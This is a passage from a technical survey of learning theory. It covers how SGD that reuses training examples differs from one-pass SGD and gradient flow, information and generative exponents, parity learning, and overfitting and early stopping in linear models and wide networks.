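Fan and Wang study a limit where the number of examples n grows in proportion to d, and SGD can also reuse its examples. The labels depend on a few hidden directions in the input. Fan and Wang's inputs have length about 1 instead of √d, so their step size corresponds to c.

Suppose each update draws one of the n examples at random. Over n updates, or about one epoch, a given example has a 37% chance of never appearing, a 37% chance of appearing once and a 26% chance of appearing more than once. These probabilities stay the same as n grows. Each appearance changes the model's output on that example by an amount that doesn't shrink with d. In linear regression, for example, it multiplies the example's residual by about 1 − c but changes the output on any other single example only by order 1/√d.

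The output on a given example therefore drifts smoothly while SGD uses other examples, and jumps when SGD uses that one. In the limit, the jump times form a *Poisson process*, in which jumps occur independently at a constant average rate. Fan and Wang prove that, over any fixed number of epochs, the training loss and the overlaps with the hidden directions follow a deterministic path, as does the test loss when the inputs are Gaussian. Two linked equations determine this path, one for a typical parameter and one for the output on a typical training example. Both have memory terms, because the parameters already depend on an example when SGD uses it again. If a batch is a vanishing fraction of the dataset, the path depends on step size and batch size only through their ratio.

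Two older descriptions are special cases. When the step size shrinks and the number of epochs grows to compensate, the jumps become small and frequent and their random part averages out, leaving gradient flow on the empirical loss. When n/d goes to infinity and the number of updates stays proportional to d, SGD almost never reuses an example. The memory terms then disappear but the sampling noise remains, which gives the known equations for one-pass SGD. For linear regression, these reduce to the equation for v above. So even with unlimited data, SGD becomes gradient flow only if the steps are also small.

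### Where diffusion approximations fail

A *stochastic differential equation* (SDE) is a popular compromise between SGD and gradient flow. It adds continuous Gaussian noise to gradient flow, with the same covariance as the sampled gradients. In Fan and Wang's limit, the SDE replaces the random jumps with Brownian motion of the same mean and variance.

For linear regression, the replacement works even with large steps, because the equations for the squared length of the parameters, their overlap with w*, and the training loss depend only on the mean and variance of the jumps. Collins–Woodfin and Paquette (2023), in *High-dimensional limit of one-pass SGD on least squares*, had already derived an SDE that gives the correct population loss for one-pass training.

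A simplified calculation shows how the SDE differs from SGD. Take a single example with residual 1, set c = 1 and ignore the influence of all other examples. After one epoch, SGD has a 37% chance of having missed the example, which leaves the residual at 1; otherwise the residual is zero. Under the SDE, the residual varies continuously, never reaches zero and has a 7% chance of ending above 1. The mean and mean square are both 0.37 under either process, so the expected squared loss is the same. The mean cube, however, is 0.37 for SGD and 1 for the SDE. In a nonlinear model the gradient depends on more than the first two moments, so training under the SDE differs from training under SGD.

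Fan and Wang simulated a linear model with 8,000 examples, 10,000 dimensions and a step size of 0.8. SGD and the SDE agreed closely on the squared length, overlap and training loss, but not on the fraction of training examples with outputs between −1 and 1. In their simulations of a nonlinear model, the SDE was accurate at a step size of 0.5, but the gap between it and SGD widened as the step size rose to 2.5.

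Schmid and Murray point out that SDEs also have a problem in sharp directions, because they contain no instability at curvature 2/η. In a direction with curvature h, the parameter's variance under SGD settles at a level proportional to 1/(2 − ηh), as in the label-noise calculation, while the SDE replaces this factor with ½. At ηh = 1.9 the SGD variance is 20 times the SDE variance, and at ηh = 2 it is infinite. Gaussian linear regression avoids this problem because ηh is only c/d in every direction. Schmid and Murray replace the SDE with equations for the mean and covariance of the parameters that keep the effect of finite steps, but these equations fail where the parameters' distribution is far from Gaussian.

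### Different minima, and what remains unproved

Fan and Wang tested whether the difference between SGD and the SDE affects the final solution. They trained two nonlinear models with each method for four epochs at step size 3, then switched to gradient flow and let it converge. Both models used 8,000 noisy examples in 10,000 dimensions, one example per update, and a loss that grows only linearly for large errors.

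In the first model, whose output was the hyperbolic tangent of w·x, SGD and the SDE separated during the four epochs, but their squared lengths and overlaps came together again under gradient flow. The two methods had probably been fluctuating differently around similar minima. In the second model, whose output was the sine of w·x, the difference persisted under gradient flow. SGD ended with a larger overlap with the hidden direction and a smaller squared length, so it had apparently reached a different kind of minimum that generalizes better. The limiting equations predicted this difference, so a few lucky runs cannot explain it.

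Still, this is one synthetic model at a very large step size. In linear regression, a step size of 3 would multiply the sampled example's residual by −2. The theory also assumes smooth functions and inputs with independent entries of equal variance, the case in which effective rank is highest.

The theorem holds the number of epochs fixed as n and d go to infinity, so it doesn't determine where very long training ends. Fan and Wang leave open whether SGD typically reaches zero training loss when the model's parameters far outnumber the training examples, and what training and test errors SGD can achieve after many epochs. They also don't explain in general when SGD, the SDE and gradient flow reach minima that generalize differently.

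## How reusing examples changes what can be learned

The memory effects in Fan and Wang's equations matter a great deal for some targets. SGD that reuses examples can find a pattern with roughly d examples, where one-pass SGD would need d² or more. Theorems that assume fresh data therefore make training look weaker than it is for these targets.

### Targets with one hidden direction

Suppose each input x has d independent standard Gaussian entries and the label is y = g(z), where z = w*·x and w* is an unknown unit vector. Statisticians call this a *single-index model*. Since w* has d unknown entries, about d examples are enough in principle to find it, though perhaps not with a fast algorithm.

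The number of examples SGD needs depends on how g breaks down into Hermite polynomials, which begin 1, z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and z⁴ − 6z² + 3. These polynomials are uncorrelated with each other when z is Gaussian. The *information exponent* k of g is the lowest degree above zero in this breakdown. *Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging* (2026) gives k = 1 for ReLU and k = 2 for |z| and z². The function g(z) = z³ − 3z has k = 3. It has no linear trend because the average of z·g(z) is 3 − 3 = 0.

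Let the model be one neuron with the same g, so that its output is g(w·x), and keep w at length 1. If m = w·w* is the overlap, the average of g(w·x)g(w*·x) is 6m³, and the population loss is

½E[(g(w·x) − y)²] = 6(1 − m³)

The slope of this loss has size 18m². With d = 1,000, a random start has an overlap of about 1/√d ≈ 0.03, where the slope is a thousandth of its value near m = 1. *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models* (Bruna and Hsu, 2025) calls this nearly flat region the "mediocrity zone".

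Population gradient flow has no trouble leaving it. If m starts at +0.03, it reaches 0.5 at about t = 1.7. One-pass SGD has to follow the same weak slope through noise. Ignoring constants, one step raises m by ηm^(k−1) on average. As in linear regression, the noise adds about η²d to the squared length of w, so scaling w back to length 1 shrinks m by a fraction of about η²d. For k of 3 or more, progress therefore requires η to be below about m^(k−2)/d, which is d^(−k/2) at the start. With the largest such step, leaving the flat region takes about

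1/(ηm^(k−2)) = d^(k−1)

steps, and every step uses up an example. For k = 3 and d = 1,000, that is a million examples to estimate 1,000 numbers.

Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online Stochastic Gradient Descent on Non-Convex Losses from High-Dimensional Inference*, proved that this rate is necessary and sufficient, up to logarithmic factors. About d log d examples are needed for k = 2, and about d for k = 1. They also found that when k is at least 2, almost all of the data goes into the initial search. Once the overlap is clearly above zero, on the order of d more examples are enough to finish learning.

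Their proof keeps the weights on a sphere and, when k is at least 3, assumes very small steps. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, removed the sphere constraint, allowed steps up to about 1/√d, and proved that ordinary one-pass SGD on a two-layer network still needs about d^(k−1) examples. This result assumes bounded labels and the *correlation loss* −y·f(x), which is the part of the squared loss that involves both the label y and the network's output f(x).

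### Two gradient steps on one example

The gradient of the squared loss ½(f(x) − y)² is f∇f − y∇f, so the label enters only through y∇f. Averaged over the population, this term measures how the label correlates with some function of x. Learning theorists treat this average as a kind of *statistical query*. In a statistical query, the learner chooses a function φ(x, y) and receives its average over the distribution, with an error of up to τ. The query is *correlational* if φ(x, y) = y·h(x). If τ is about 1/√n, the typical error with n examples, a fast learner that uses only correlational queries needs about d^(k/2) examples, or roughly 32,000 here. A version of SGD that smooths the loss achieves this rate, and in 2023 Abbe and others conjectured that reusing data could not improve on it.

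Two steps on the same example can beat it. Give the neuron an activation function σ, let u = w·x be its input, and ignore f∇f, which does not involve the label. The first step adds ηyσ′(u)x to the weights. Because ‖x‖² is about d, this changes the neuron's input on the same example from u to u + cyσ′(u), where c = ηd. The second step then moves the weights in the direction

yσ′(u + cyσ′(u))x = yσ′(u)x + cy²σ′(u)σ″(u)x + …

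The new term contains the squared label and is comparable in size to the old term when η is about 1/d. A fresh example in the second step would not produce the new term, because a step on one example barely changes the output on another, and that small change would depend on the first example's label rather than the second's.

Squaring the label helps because

(z³ − 3z)² = 6 + 18(z² − 1) + 9(z⁴ − 6z² + 3) + (z⁶ − 15z⁴ + 45z² − 15)

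The coefficient of 18 on z² − 1 means that y² has information exponent 2. The pull toward w* is now proportional to m instead of m², and the data requirement falls from a million examples to about d log d, or 7,000. The next term in the expansion contains y³. The average of z·y³ is 324, so y³ has information exponent 1 and pulls toward w* even at zero overlap.

In 2024 Damian and others defined the *generative exponent* of g as the smallest information exponent that any transformation of the label can produce. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes that for polynomials it is 2 if g is even and 1 otherwise. Even functions are harder because any transformation of an even label is still even in z and so has no correlation with z. For some other functions, such as z²exp(−z²), which has information exponent 4, no transformation lowers the exponent. Almost every label this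 function produces comes from two values of z², one below 1 and one above, and their contributions to the average of z² − 1 cancel exactly, so its generative exponent is also 4.

### What reuse achieves

Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, tested this with a single ReLU neuron, 5,000 dimensions and batches of 15,000 examples. On the target z³ − 3z, the neuron's weights clearly overlapped with w* after two steps of gradient descent on one fixed batch. With a new batch at every step, the neuron learned nothing, although training used more data in total. On the even target z⁴ − 6z² + 3, neither method made progress.

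Their theorem matches these results. With a batch size proportional to d and a suitable smooth activation, two steps are enough to learn every direction that correlates with some polynomial of the label. If no transformation of the label correlates with any hidden direction, no fixed number of steps is enough as d grows.

A network with nonzero overlap may still predict poorly. Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024) proved in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* that a two-layer network trained with reused examples can reach a small test error. If g is any polynomial, about d examples suffice, up to logarithmic factors. If g has a generative exponent p of 2 or more, about d^(p−1) suffice. When p exceeds 2, fewer may be enough, since the lower bound for fast statistical-query learners is d^(p/2).

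For convenience, the proof trains the first layer before the second, gives the two steps on each example different sizes, and builds the activation functions from Hermite polynomials. In an experiment closer to ordinary practice, Lee and colleagues trained a network of 1,024 ReLU neurons on z³ − 3z, with squared loss and a step size of 1/d. Full-batch gradient descent reached a low test error with a number of examples roughly proportional to d, but one-pass SGD didn't find the direction even with on the order of d² examples. A theorem that one-pass SGD cannot find some feature is therefore weak evidence that a network trained for several epochs has not found it.

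### The step size decides which exponent applies

The squared-label term is proportional to c = ηd, so it disappears as the step size goes to zero. Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025), in *From Information to Generative Exponent*, worked out what happens in between. In their algorithm, the first step on each example has size η and the second has its own, separately chosen size. For z³ − 3z and a suitable activation, the number of examples needed is about the smaller of

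d² and d/(ηd)²

up to logarithmic factors. The switch occurs at η = d^(−3/2). With d = 1,000, and ignoring constants and logarithms, this gives:

| First step size η | ηd | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 0.0003 | 0.3 | 11,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 100,000 |
| 0.00003 | 0.03 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.00001 | 0.01 | 1,000,000 |

Every row uses each example twice, so reuse alone brings no benefit if the first step is too small.

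Tsiolis and colleagues also produced the squared label by updating the output weight and then the hidden weights on the same example, instead of updating the same weights twice. In a 50-dimensional simulation of this method, the number of examples needed stayed constant until η reached a threshold, then fell in proportion to 1/η².

### The full-batch puzzle

Tsiolis and colleagues point out that the best known guarantees for full-batch gradient flow with squared loss still depend on the information exponent. This seems to conflict with the results above, because full-batch gradient flow uses the whole dataset at every moment and so should benefit most from reuse. Tsiolis and colleagues take this dependence as a sign that the step size matters. Dandi and colleagues had expected gradient flow on the empirical loss to learn the same directions as their two large steps, but they did not prove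 it.

A rough calculation supports Dandi and colleagues. With n examples, each contributes 1/n of the gradient. After training time t, an example's own gradient has changed the neuron's input on that example by about (dt/n)yσ′(u), so dt/n plays the role that c played in the two-step calculation. If n is proportional to d, dt/n reaches a fixed size after a fixed training time, however small the steps are. The effect depends on how far an example has moved the weights in total. The known guarantees may be loose, because they give a sufficient number of examples, not a necessary one.

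Work from 2026 has settled only part of this. Kovačević, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD*, study targets with information exponent 2, beginning with y = z². On the correlation loss, full-batch gradient flow does no better here than one-pass SGD, and both need about d log d examples. The flow converges to the top eigenvector of the matrix

(2/n) Σ yᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ

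On average, this matrix has eigenvalue 6 along w* and 2 in every other direction. But an example with an unusually large label adds a spurious eigenvalue of about 2yᵢd/n along its own input. The largest of n such labels is about 2 log n, so the spurious eigenvalue exceeds 6 when n is below roughly (2/3)d log n. For d = 1,000, this happens with fewer than about 5,800 examples.

If g instead levels off at a large constant, no single label can dominate. Full-batch gradient flow then succeeds with a number of examples proportional to d, while one-pass SGD on the same target needs about d log d. For the squared loss, Kovačević and colleagues prove that full-batch gradient descent from a small start recovers w* exactly, in a number of steps proportional to log d. The gain comes from many passes over the same data. A label transformation can't explain it, because both targets are even and so have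 a generative exponent of 2. The gain is modest, since log d is only about 7 when d = 1,000.

Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, describe how full-batch gradient descent finds such directions. It first follows the large gradients and learns the directions that some transformation of the labels can reveal. If n/d is above a threshold, the loss then curves downward toward the remaining directions, and longer training finds them. For y = z² and one neuron with GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, the predicted threshold is 6 examples per dimension, which matches their simulations. The best known algorithm needs only 0.5 examples per dimension. Montanari and Wang prove the curvature result for any fixed number of steps, but support its link to later training with a heuristic argument and simulations.

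The puzzle about gradient flow was still open for information exponents of 3 or more in June 2026, when Kovačević and colleagues listed higher exponents as future work. Dandi and colleagues' theorem covers full-batch training on targets such as z³ − 3z, but only with large steps.

### Parity

The information exponent can also grow with the number of hidden directions. Barzilai and Shamir show that a product of p bounded functions with average zero, each depending on its own hidden direction, has exponent p. One-pass SGD then needs about d^(p−1) examples. *Parity* is an extreme version of such a target, in which the input is d random bits, each 1 or −1, and the label is the product of the bits in an unknown subset.

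The population gradient barely depends on which subset is correct. For each weight, the label affects the gradient only through the average of y·h(x), where h is the derivative of the network's output with respect to that weight. The parity functions of the 2ᵈ possible subsets are uncorrelated, so the squares of this average, summed over all subsets, equal the mean square of h. When that mean square is 1, the average for a single subset has a typical size of 2^(−d/2).

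For d = 100 this is about 10⁻¹⁵, far below the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic for numbers near 1. Estimating it would take about 10³⁰ random examples. Gradient flow on the population loss would therefore follow almost the same path for nearly every subset.

Yet parity is easy for an algorithm that looks at individual examples. If we write the bits as 0 and 1, the label is a sum modulo 2, and each example gives one linear equation in d unknowns. With d = 100, Gaussian elimination on 110 examples identifies the subset with probability above 99.9%. Kearns proved in the 1990s that no efficient algorithm can learn parities from statistical queries. Researchers often cite such results as limits on SGD, because a batch gradient looks like a noisy answer to a query.

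### When sampled gradients reveal individual examples

The comparison between gradients and statistical queries depends on the kind of noise. In *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) showed that whether it holds depends on the batch size b and the gradient precision ρ. In their model, each step draws b fresh examples, clips the entries of each example's gradient to [−1, 1], averages the clipped gradients, and rounds the result to a multiple of ρ.

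- If bρ is below 1/8, SGD on a suitable network can imitate any learner that works from examples, including Gaussian elimination.
- If bρ² is larger than a constant times a logarithmic factor, SGD can learn nothing that statistical queries could not.

The logarithmic factor depends on the network's size and the number of steps. At ρ = 1/1,024, or about ten bits of precision, imitation is possible for batches of fewer than 128 examples. The theorem that limits training to statistical queries applies only to batches well above a million examples. Neither result covers the batch sizes in between.

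The first condition works because one example can change the average over a batch of b examples by 1/b. If rounding is finer than that, the average determines exactly how many examples in the batch have a given property. Abbe and colleagues use such counts in a procedure that extracts complete examples. At each step, the procedure counts the examples that begin with a given string of bits. If exactly one does, the same gradient also gives its remaining bits. If several do, the procedure adds one bit to the string, chosen at random in proportion to the counts, and tries again on a new batch. Once it has extracted enough examples, it runs the learner on them.

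When rounding is coarse and the batch size b is large, rounding removes the sampling error, which is about 1/√b. The rounded batch gradient then contains no usable information beyond the population gradient.

The order of limits matters here too. SGD can do no more than statistical queries allow if b goes to infinity while ρ stays fixed, but it can imitate any learner if ρ goes to zero while b stays fixed. Every SGD batch here is fresh, so this extra power doesn't come from reusing examples. It doesn't require random batches either, because full-batch gradient descent on m examples can imitate any learner that uses m examples if ρ is below 1/(8m).

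The proof uses specially constructed networks that contain a circuit for the learner's computation and draw its random bits from their initial weights. Their activation function has five linear pieces, with a flat one in the middle that keeps rounding errors from shifting weights that should stay fixed. ReLU units would also work, but only if some of the weights were frozen during training. Barzilai and Shamir call an earlier construction of this kind "highly synthetic" and note strong experimental evidence that standard networks trained with SGD struggle to learn parities. The theorem shows that a statistical-query bound alone does not establish a limit on SGD, but it gives no reason to expect ordinary training to learn parities.

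Barzilai and Shamir prove a limit on learning for an ordinary two-layer network trained on the correlation loss, with one new example per step and a step size of at most 1/d. The target is sin(v·x), a continuous analogue of parity, where x is Gaussian and v is an unknown vector of length √d. For large enough d, the loss very probably stays almost exactly at its starting value for at least exp(d^(1/3)) steps. The proof uses the actual noise of SGD, without added errors or rounding, but it doesn't cover training that reuses examples.

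## When training fits the wrong labels in a fixed dataset

When training reuses examples, it learns more from each one, including any error in its label. Unlike label noise that is redrawn each time an example is used, these errors push the model toward the same wrong labels in every epoch, and how much the model fits them depends largely on how long training runs.

### When noise enters a linear model

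Suppose that each label is w*·x plus noise of variance σ², and that gradient flow starts at zero and runs on the empirical squared loss of n examples. The flow then splits into separate equations along the eigenvectors of the dataset's covariance matrix. For an eigenvector v, the eigenvalue s is the average of (v·x)² over the examples. If e is the error in the learned weight along v, then

de/dt = −se + z

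where z = (1/n) Σ εᵢ(v·xᵢ) is the combined pull of the label errors εᵢ. In a fixed dataset z never changes, and its variance across datasets is σ²s/n. The solution is

e(t) = e(0)e^(−st) + (z/s)(1 − e^(−st))

The first term is the signal that the flow has yet to learn, and population gradient flow has only this term. The second is noise, with variance

σ²(1 − e^(−st))²/(ns)

Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, derive the same formula. With n = 1,000 and σ = 1, it gives these variances for a strong and a weak direction:

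| Training time t | s = 1 | s = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.000001 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.00002 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.009 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.4 |
| no limit | 0.001 | 1 |

The weak direction ends up with a thousand times as much noise, but takes a thousand times as long to get there.

The common summary "signal first, noise later" is true only if the signal lies mostly in the strong directions, because within a single direction the flow fits the same fraction, 1 − e^(−st), of the signal and the noise. Suppose the true weights are 1 along the strong direction and 0.1 along the weak one. The total squared error in the two weights falls from 1.01 to about 0.011 at t = 10, then climbs to 0.4 at t = 1,000 and eventually to 1. Population gradient flow with the same eigenvalues predicts 0.010 at t = 10, which is close, and zero at t = 10,000, which is badly wrong. Which theory applies therefore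 depends on when training stops. But if the true weight along the weak direction were 3, stopping at t = 10 would leave a squared error of almost 9, and training to completion would give a lower error.

### What early stopping can save

A weight error in a weak direction does little harm to predictions if new inputs also vary little along that direction. If their variance there is 0.001, a squared weight error of 1 adds only 0.001 to the squared prediction error. The error does more harm when the direction's variance is smaller in the dataset than in new inputs, which happens when the number of examples n is close to the number of inputs d. With 1,000 examples and 940 independent inputs of variance 1, the smallest eigenvalue of the dataset's covariance matrix is only about 0.001. *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (2017) analyzes this case and recommends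 early stopping, because the directions that overfit worst are also the slowest to learn.

Stopping early can reduce the error substantially. For Gaussian inputs, complete training in this example gives an expected squared error of d/(n − d − 1), or about 16, excluding the label noise itself. If the squares of the true weights add up to 1, predicting zero everywhere gives an error of 1, and *ridge regression*, which adds a penalty λ‖w‖² to the loss, gives about 0.60 with the best λ. Ali and colleagues prove that gradient flow stopped at the best time has at most 1.22 times the error of ridge regression, averaged over the possible directions of w*, or at most about 0.73 here.

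They also show that, for every stopping time t, the error of gradient flow in the weights is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression with λ = 1/t. Ridge regression keeps a fraction s/(s + λ) of the fitted weight in each direction, while gradient flow keeps 1 − e^(−st). Early stopping therefore works much like weight decay here, although choosing when to stop usually requires held-out data.

### Feature learning and overfitting in wide networks

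A linear model's eigenvectors stay fixed during training, but a neural network also learns which directions to use. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, find a similar separation of time scales there. Their network has m neurons and outputs

(1/m) Σ aᵢσ(wᵢ·x)

with every wᵢ held at length 1. The labels depend on one hidden direction in the input, plus noise. Training is gradient flow on the empirical loss of n = αmd examples, and α stays fixed as the network grows. In many of their calculations α is 0.3, or about three parameters per example.

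Their method, *dynamical mean-field theory*, comes from statistical physics. The prediction error on each example is a random function of the parameters, and they replace it with a Gaussian random function that has the same mean and covariance. They then let n and d go to infinity together, which reduces training to equations for a few quantities, such as the typical output weight a and the overlap of a neuron with the hidden direction. Finally, they let m grow. The equations are exact for the Gaussian version and approximate for real two-layer networks, but they closely match simulations of SGD on those networks.

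If the output weights start at a size that doesn't depend on m, training has three phases, in units where finding the hidden direction takes a time of order 1:

- By a time of order 1, the network learns the hidden direction, and training and test error fall together.
- Between 1 and m, training error falls slowly while test error stays roughly constant.
- From about m onward, the network fits the noise. Training error goes to zero, test error rises, and the overlap with the hidden direction shrinks to order 1/√m. Montanari and Urbani call this last effect *feature unlearning*.

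Overfitting comes late because it needs large output weights. By a 1996 theorem of Bartlett, the network's ability to fit random labels is at most proportional to the average size of the output weights aᵢ times √(d/n), where √(d/n) = 1/√(αm) here. Fitting noise of standard deviation τ therefore requires output weights of at least order τ√(αm). With m = 10,000, α = 0.3 and τ = 0.3, that is about 16, ignoring constants. Early in training, the mismatch between the dataset and the population increases the output weights by only about t/m.

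If they start at order √m instead, the network can fit noise almost from the beginning. It first learns the best linear approximation to the target, in a time of only 1/m. The neurons then move perpendicular to the hidden direction, which lowers the training error without changing the test error. In one of Montanari and Urbani's examples, a single neuron with a linear and a quadratic part generates the labels, with τ = 0.3. Their formulas give a test loss of at least 0.295 for the large start. With the small start, the test loss falls to 0.045, the lowest value possible with this noise, but rises to at least about 0.295 if training continues long enough.

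Training to completion therefore erases most of the advantage of a good initialization. A theorem about the infinitely wide network on unlimited data describes only the first phase of the run well, and a theorem about interpolation describes only the last.

*A scenario for learning in overparametrized neural networks* (2025), a summary from Urbani's institute, IPhT, presents the separation as a robust explanation of why huge networks work, because it grows with network size. That comparison keeps α fixed, so the dataset grows in proportion to the network, and it doesn't show that widening a network on the same data delays overfitting. The paper also proves only that the gap between training and test error stays small until a time of order m^(1/4), which is 10 for 10,000 neurons, while its approximate theory puts overfitting at a time of order 10,000.

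### Unlearning without wrong labels

Feature unlearning can happen even in one-pass SGD, where no example is reused, so it does not require overfitting to a fixed dataset. Imai, Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026), in *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning*, study one-pass SGD on a similar network, with a batch size proportional to d. In the infinite-width limit, two equations describe training, one for the overlap R with the hidden direction and one for the output weight a. R quickly reaches equilibrium for the current value of a, and then both change slowly.

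As an example of where the drift can lead, let the activation be z + (z² − 1) and the target z − (z² − 1), so their quadratic parts have opposite signs. The linear part of the network's output is proportional to aR and the quadratic part to aR². Under the equations of Imai and colleagues, with a = 1 initially, R rises quickly from 0 to about 0.19. Then a grows without limit and R decays like t^(−1/3), with aR approaching 1. The linear part therefore approaches the target's, and the quadratic part, which has the wrong sign, disappears.

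Excluding label noise, the population loss falls throughout training, from 1.5 at the start to 1.4 when the overlap peaks and 1 at the end. The network lowers its loss by unlearning the feature, whereas in Montanari and Urbani's last phase the test error rises. A shrinking overlap is therefore poor evidence that a network has begun to fit wrong labels. For some other targets, the outcome depends on the initial output weight a, and the theorem's condition for unlearning is that a starts above a threshold.

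### When a wide network never fits the noise

Given enough examples, some networks don't overfit however long they train. *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2025) proves this for gradient flow from small initial weights. If the number of examples exceeds a constant times d³ log d, where d is the input dimension, the trained network is close to the ordinary least squares solution, the linear function that best fits the training labels. This holds at any width, even if the network is wide enough to fit every label exactly.

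The proof relies on a phase called *early alignment*. When the weights are tiny, neurons rotate long before they grow. A neuron with weights w turns according to the vector

D(w) = (1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ, summed over the examples with w·xᵢ > 0

With few examples, D depends on which ones activate the neuron, so neurons can settle in many directions. As the number of examples n grows, D gets close to its expected value for all w at once, with an error of about √(d log n/n). If the labels are linear in x plus noise, and x and −x are equally likely, the expected value is half the input covariance matrix times the true weight vector β* for every w. Neurons with positive output weights then all turn toward this expected value, and those with negative output weights turn the opposite way.

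After that, every neuron in the positive group is active on the same examples, those with β*·x > 0. Together they compute one linear function on that half of the data, and the negative group does the same on the other half. Neither group can fit a single wrong label separately from the examples around it, because no neuron is active on one example but not on its neighbors. Each group converges to the least-squares solution on its half. The final function is nearly linear, and its expected error beyond the noise is of order d/n. The flow stops at a point that is not a global minimum of the training loss.

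The theorem's assumptions are restrictive. Besides linear labels and symmetric inputs, it requires an input covariance close to the identity and a gap around the boundary between the two halves, meaning that |β*·x| must always exceed a fixed multiple of ‖x‖/√d. Gaussian inputs violate the gap condition. Each neuron's output weight must also start at least twice as large as its input weights. The theorem also requires many examples, since d³ log d is about 4.6 million when d = 100.

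The main experiment drops the gap and the condition on initial weights. It uses SGD to train a network of 10,000 neurons on Gaussian inputs of dimension 5. With fewer than about 3,000 examples, the network interpolated and had a much higher test loss than least squares. With more, it stopped interpolating, even though it had 60,000 parameters, and its test loss was only slightly higher than least squares. At 5,000 examples, 91% of the neurons were closely aligned with the least-squares solution, compared with 31% at 500.

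Qiao and colleagues also found networks that cannot settle at an interpolating solution, but their argument needs large steps. Boursier and Flammarion's argument works for infinitely small steps, and they regard the two mechanisms as complementary. They say the loss of directions is specific to ReLU and its close relatives, yet they saw similar behavior with the smooth GeLU activation, so their proof probably doesn't capture everything that prevents interpolation.

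Much of the apparent conflict between this result and Montanari and Urbani's last phase, in which the network does fit the noise, comes from the order in which they take limits. They take d to infinity with n/d fixed, and only then increase the width, so n never comes near d³ log d.

### How a second pass can undo the first

Overfitting takes a long time in the wide networks above, if it happens at all, but for some convex losses it takes only one extra epoch. Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025), in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, study losses whose slope is bounded but may jump, like that of |w| at zero. One pass over n examples with a step size of order 1/√n brings the population loss to within order 1/√n of its minimum, which is the best rate any method can guarantee. They prove that a second pass with the same step size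 can raise this gap to a constant that doesn't shrink as n grows.

In general, the worst-case excess loss after T steps, from the end of the second pass onward, is of order

1/(ηT) + η√T

as long as this is below a constant and the number of passes is at most n. With n = 10,000 and η = 0.01, the second term is about 1.4 after two passes, compared with a one-pass rate of 0.01. Much smaller steps avoid the problem. With η = n^(−3/2) and n passes, both terms are again 1/√n, but training costs n times as much.

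The construction has the same effect as fitting wrong labels, although it contains none, because it exploits chance features of the particular dataset. It uses more than 2ⁿ candidate directions that overlap only partly. Each example is a random subset of these directions that includes each one with probability ½, and the loss on an example rises if the parameters point far enough along any direction in its subset. A given direction is missing from all n examples with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so with more than 2ⁿ candidates, at least one is probably missing from the whole dataset. Moving along that direction doesn't raise the training loss, but moving far enough raises the loss on a new example with probability ½.

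SGD would not normally move that way, so the loss has a second part that steers it. This part has kinks, where a tiny change in the parameters can switch the gradient to a different direction. During the first pass, the parameters barely move, but their small digits record which examples SGD has used. In the second pass, this record determines which side of each kink the parameters are on, and the resulting gradients lead toward the missing direction. This cannot work during the first pass, because each fresh example has probability ½ of including any direction chosen before it was drawn. Full-batch gradient descent is vulnerable from its second step, since its first step already uses the whole dataset.

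This is an artificial worst case that needs more than 500 parameters per example and a loss designed to store data. The constant is also tiny, about 1/24,000 in the part of the proof that covers 34 or more passes. The theorem therefore shows that a one-pass guarantee can fail to extend to later passes, but it provides little information about how much those passes would harm ordinary training.

Smooth losses behave better, and *Train faster, generalize better* (2015) built a general method on the reason. The method compares two SGD runs that use the same order on datasets differing in one example. If the loss is convex and its gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, a step of size at most 2/β on a shared example never moves the two runs further apart. Only the differing example can separate them. It comes up once per pass and adds at most 2ηG to the distance, where G is the largest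 slope of the loss. After T steps, the two runs' losses on any example therefore differ by at most 2G²ηT/n on average. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) states this bound for general step sizes. The bound also limits the expected gap between training and population loss. With G = 1 and the numbers above, it is 0.04 after two passes.

A kink in the loss removes this protection. If two runs are at 0.001 and −0.001 on the loss |w|, a step of 0.01 moves them to −0.009 and 0.009, so the distance between them grows from 0.002 to 0.018 even though both used the same example. Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, prove that T such steps of size η can add a term of order η√T to the distance. In their worst case, each step is perpendicular to the displacement so far, so by Pythagoras the T steps end η√T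 from the starting point.

In linear regression, where the loss is smooth, more passes can even help. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) proves that, for large datasets with a fixed number of input variables, the error of one-pass SGD is at least proportional to the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the input covariance, and that enough passes with a suitable step size remove this factor. One pass is too short to learn the signal in directions where the inputs vary little, and with so many examples the noise in those directions stays small.

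ReLU networks are neither smooth nor convex, so none of these theorems determines how many passes over the data are too many for them. For language models, the evidence comes from experiments with repeated text.

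## Memorizing or generalizing in diffusion models and in-context learning

Researchers can rarely write down the function that minimizes a network's loss, so they usually have to infer from its errors which solution training has reached. Diffusion models and in-context learning are exceptions. In both, one formula gives the best predictor for the finite training data and, for simple data distributions, another gives the best predictor for unlimited data. Researchers can therefore check which predictor a network is closer to at each point in training.

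### The denoising objective

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step. To train one, developers mix a training image x with Gaussian noise z,

u = ρx + σz, where ρ² + σ² = 1

and have a network f predict z from u. With n training images, the loss at noise level σ is

(1/n) Σ E‖f(ρxᵢ + σz) − z‖²

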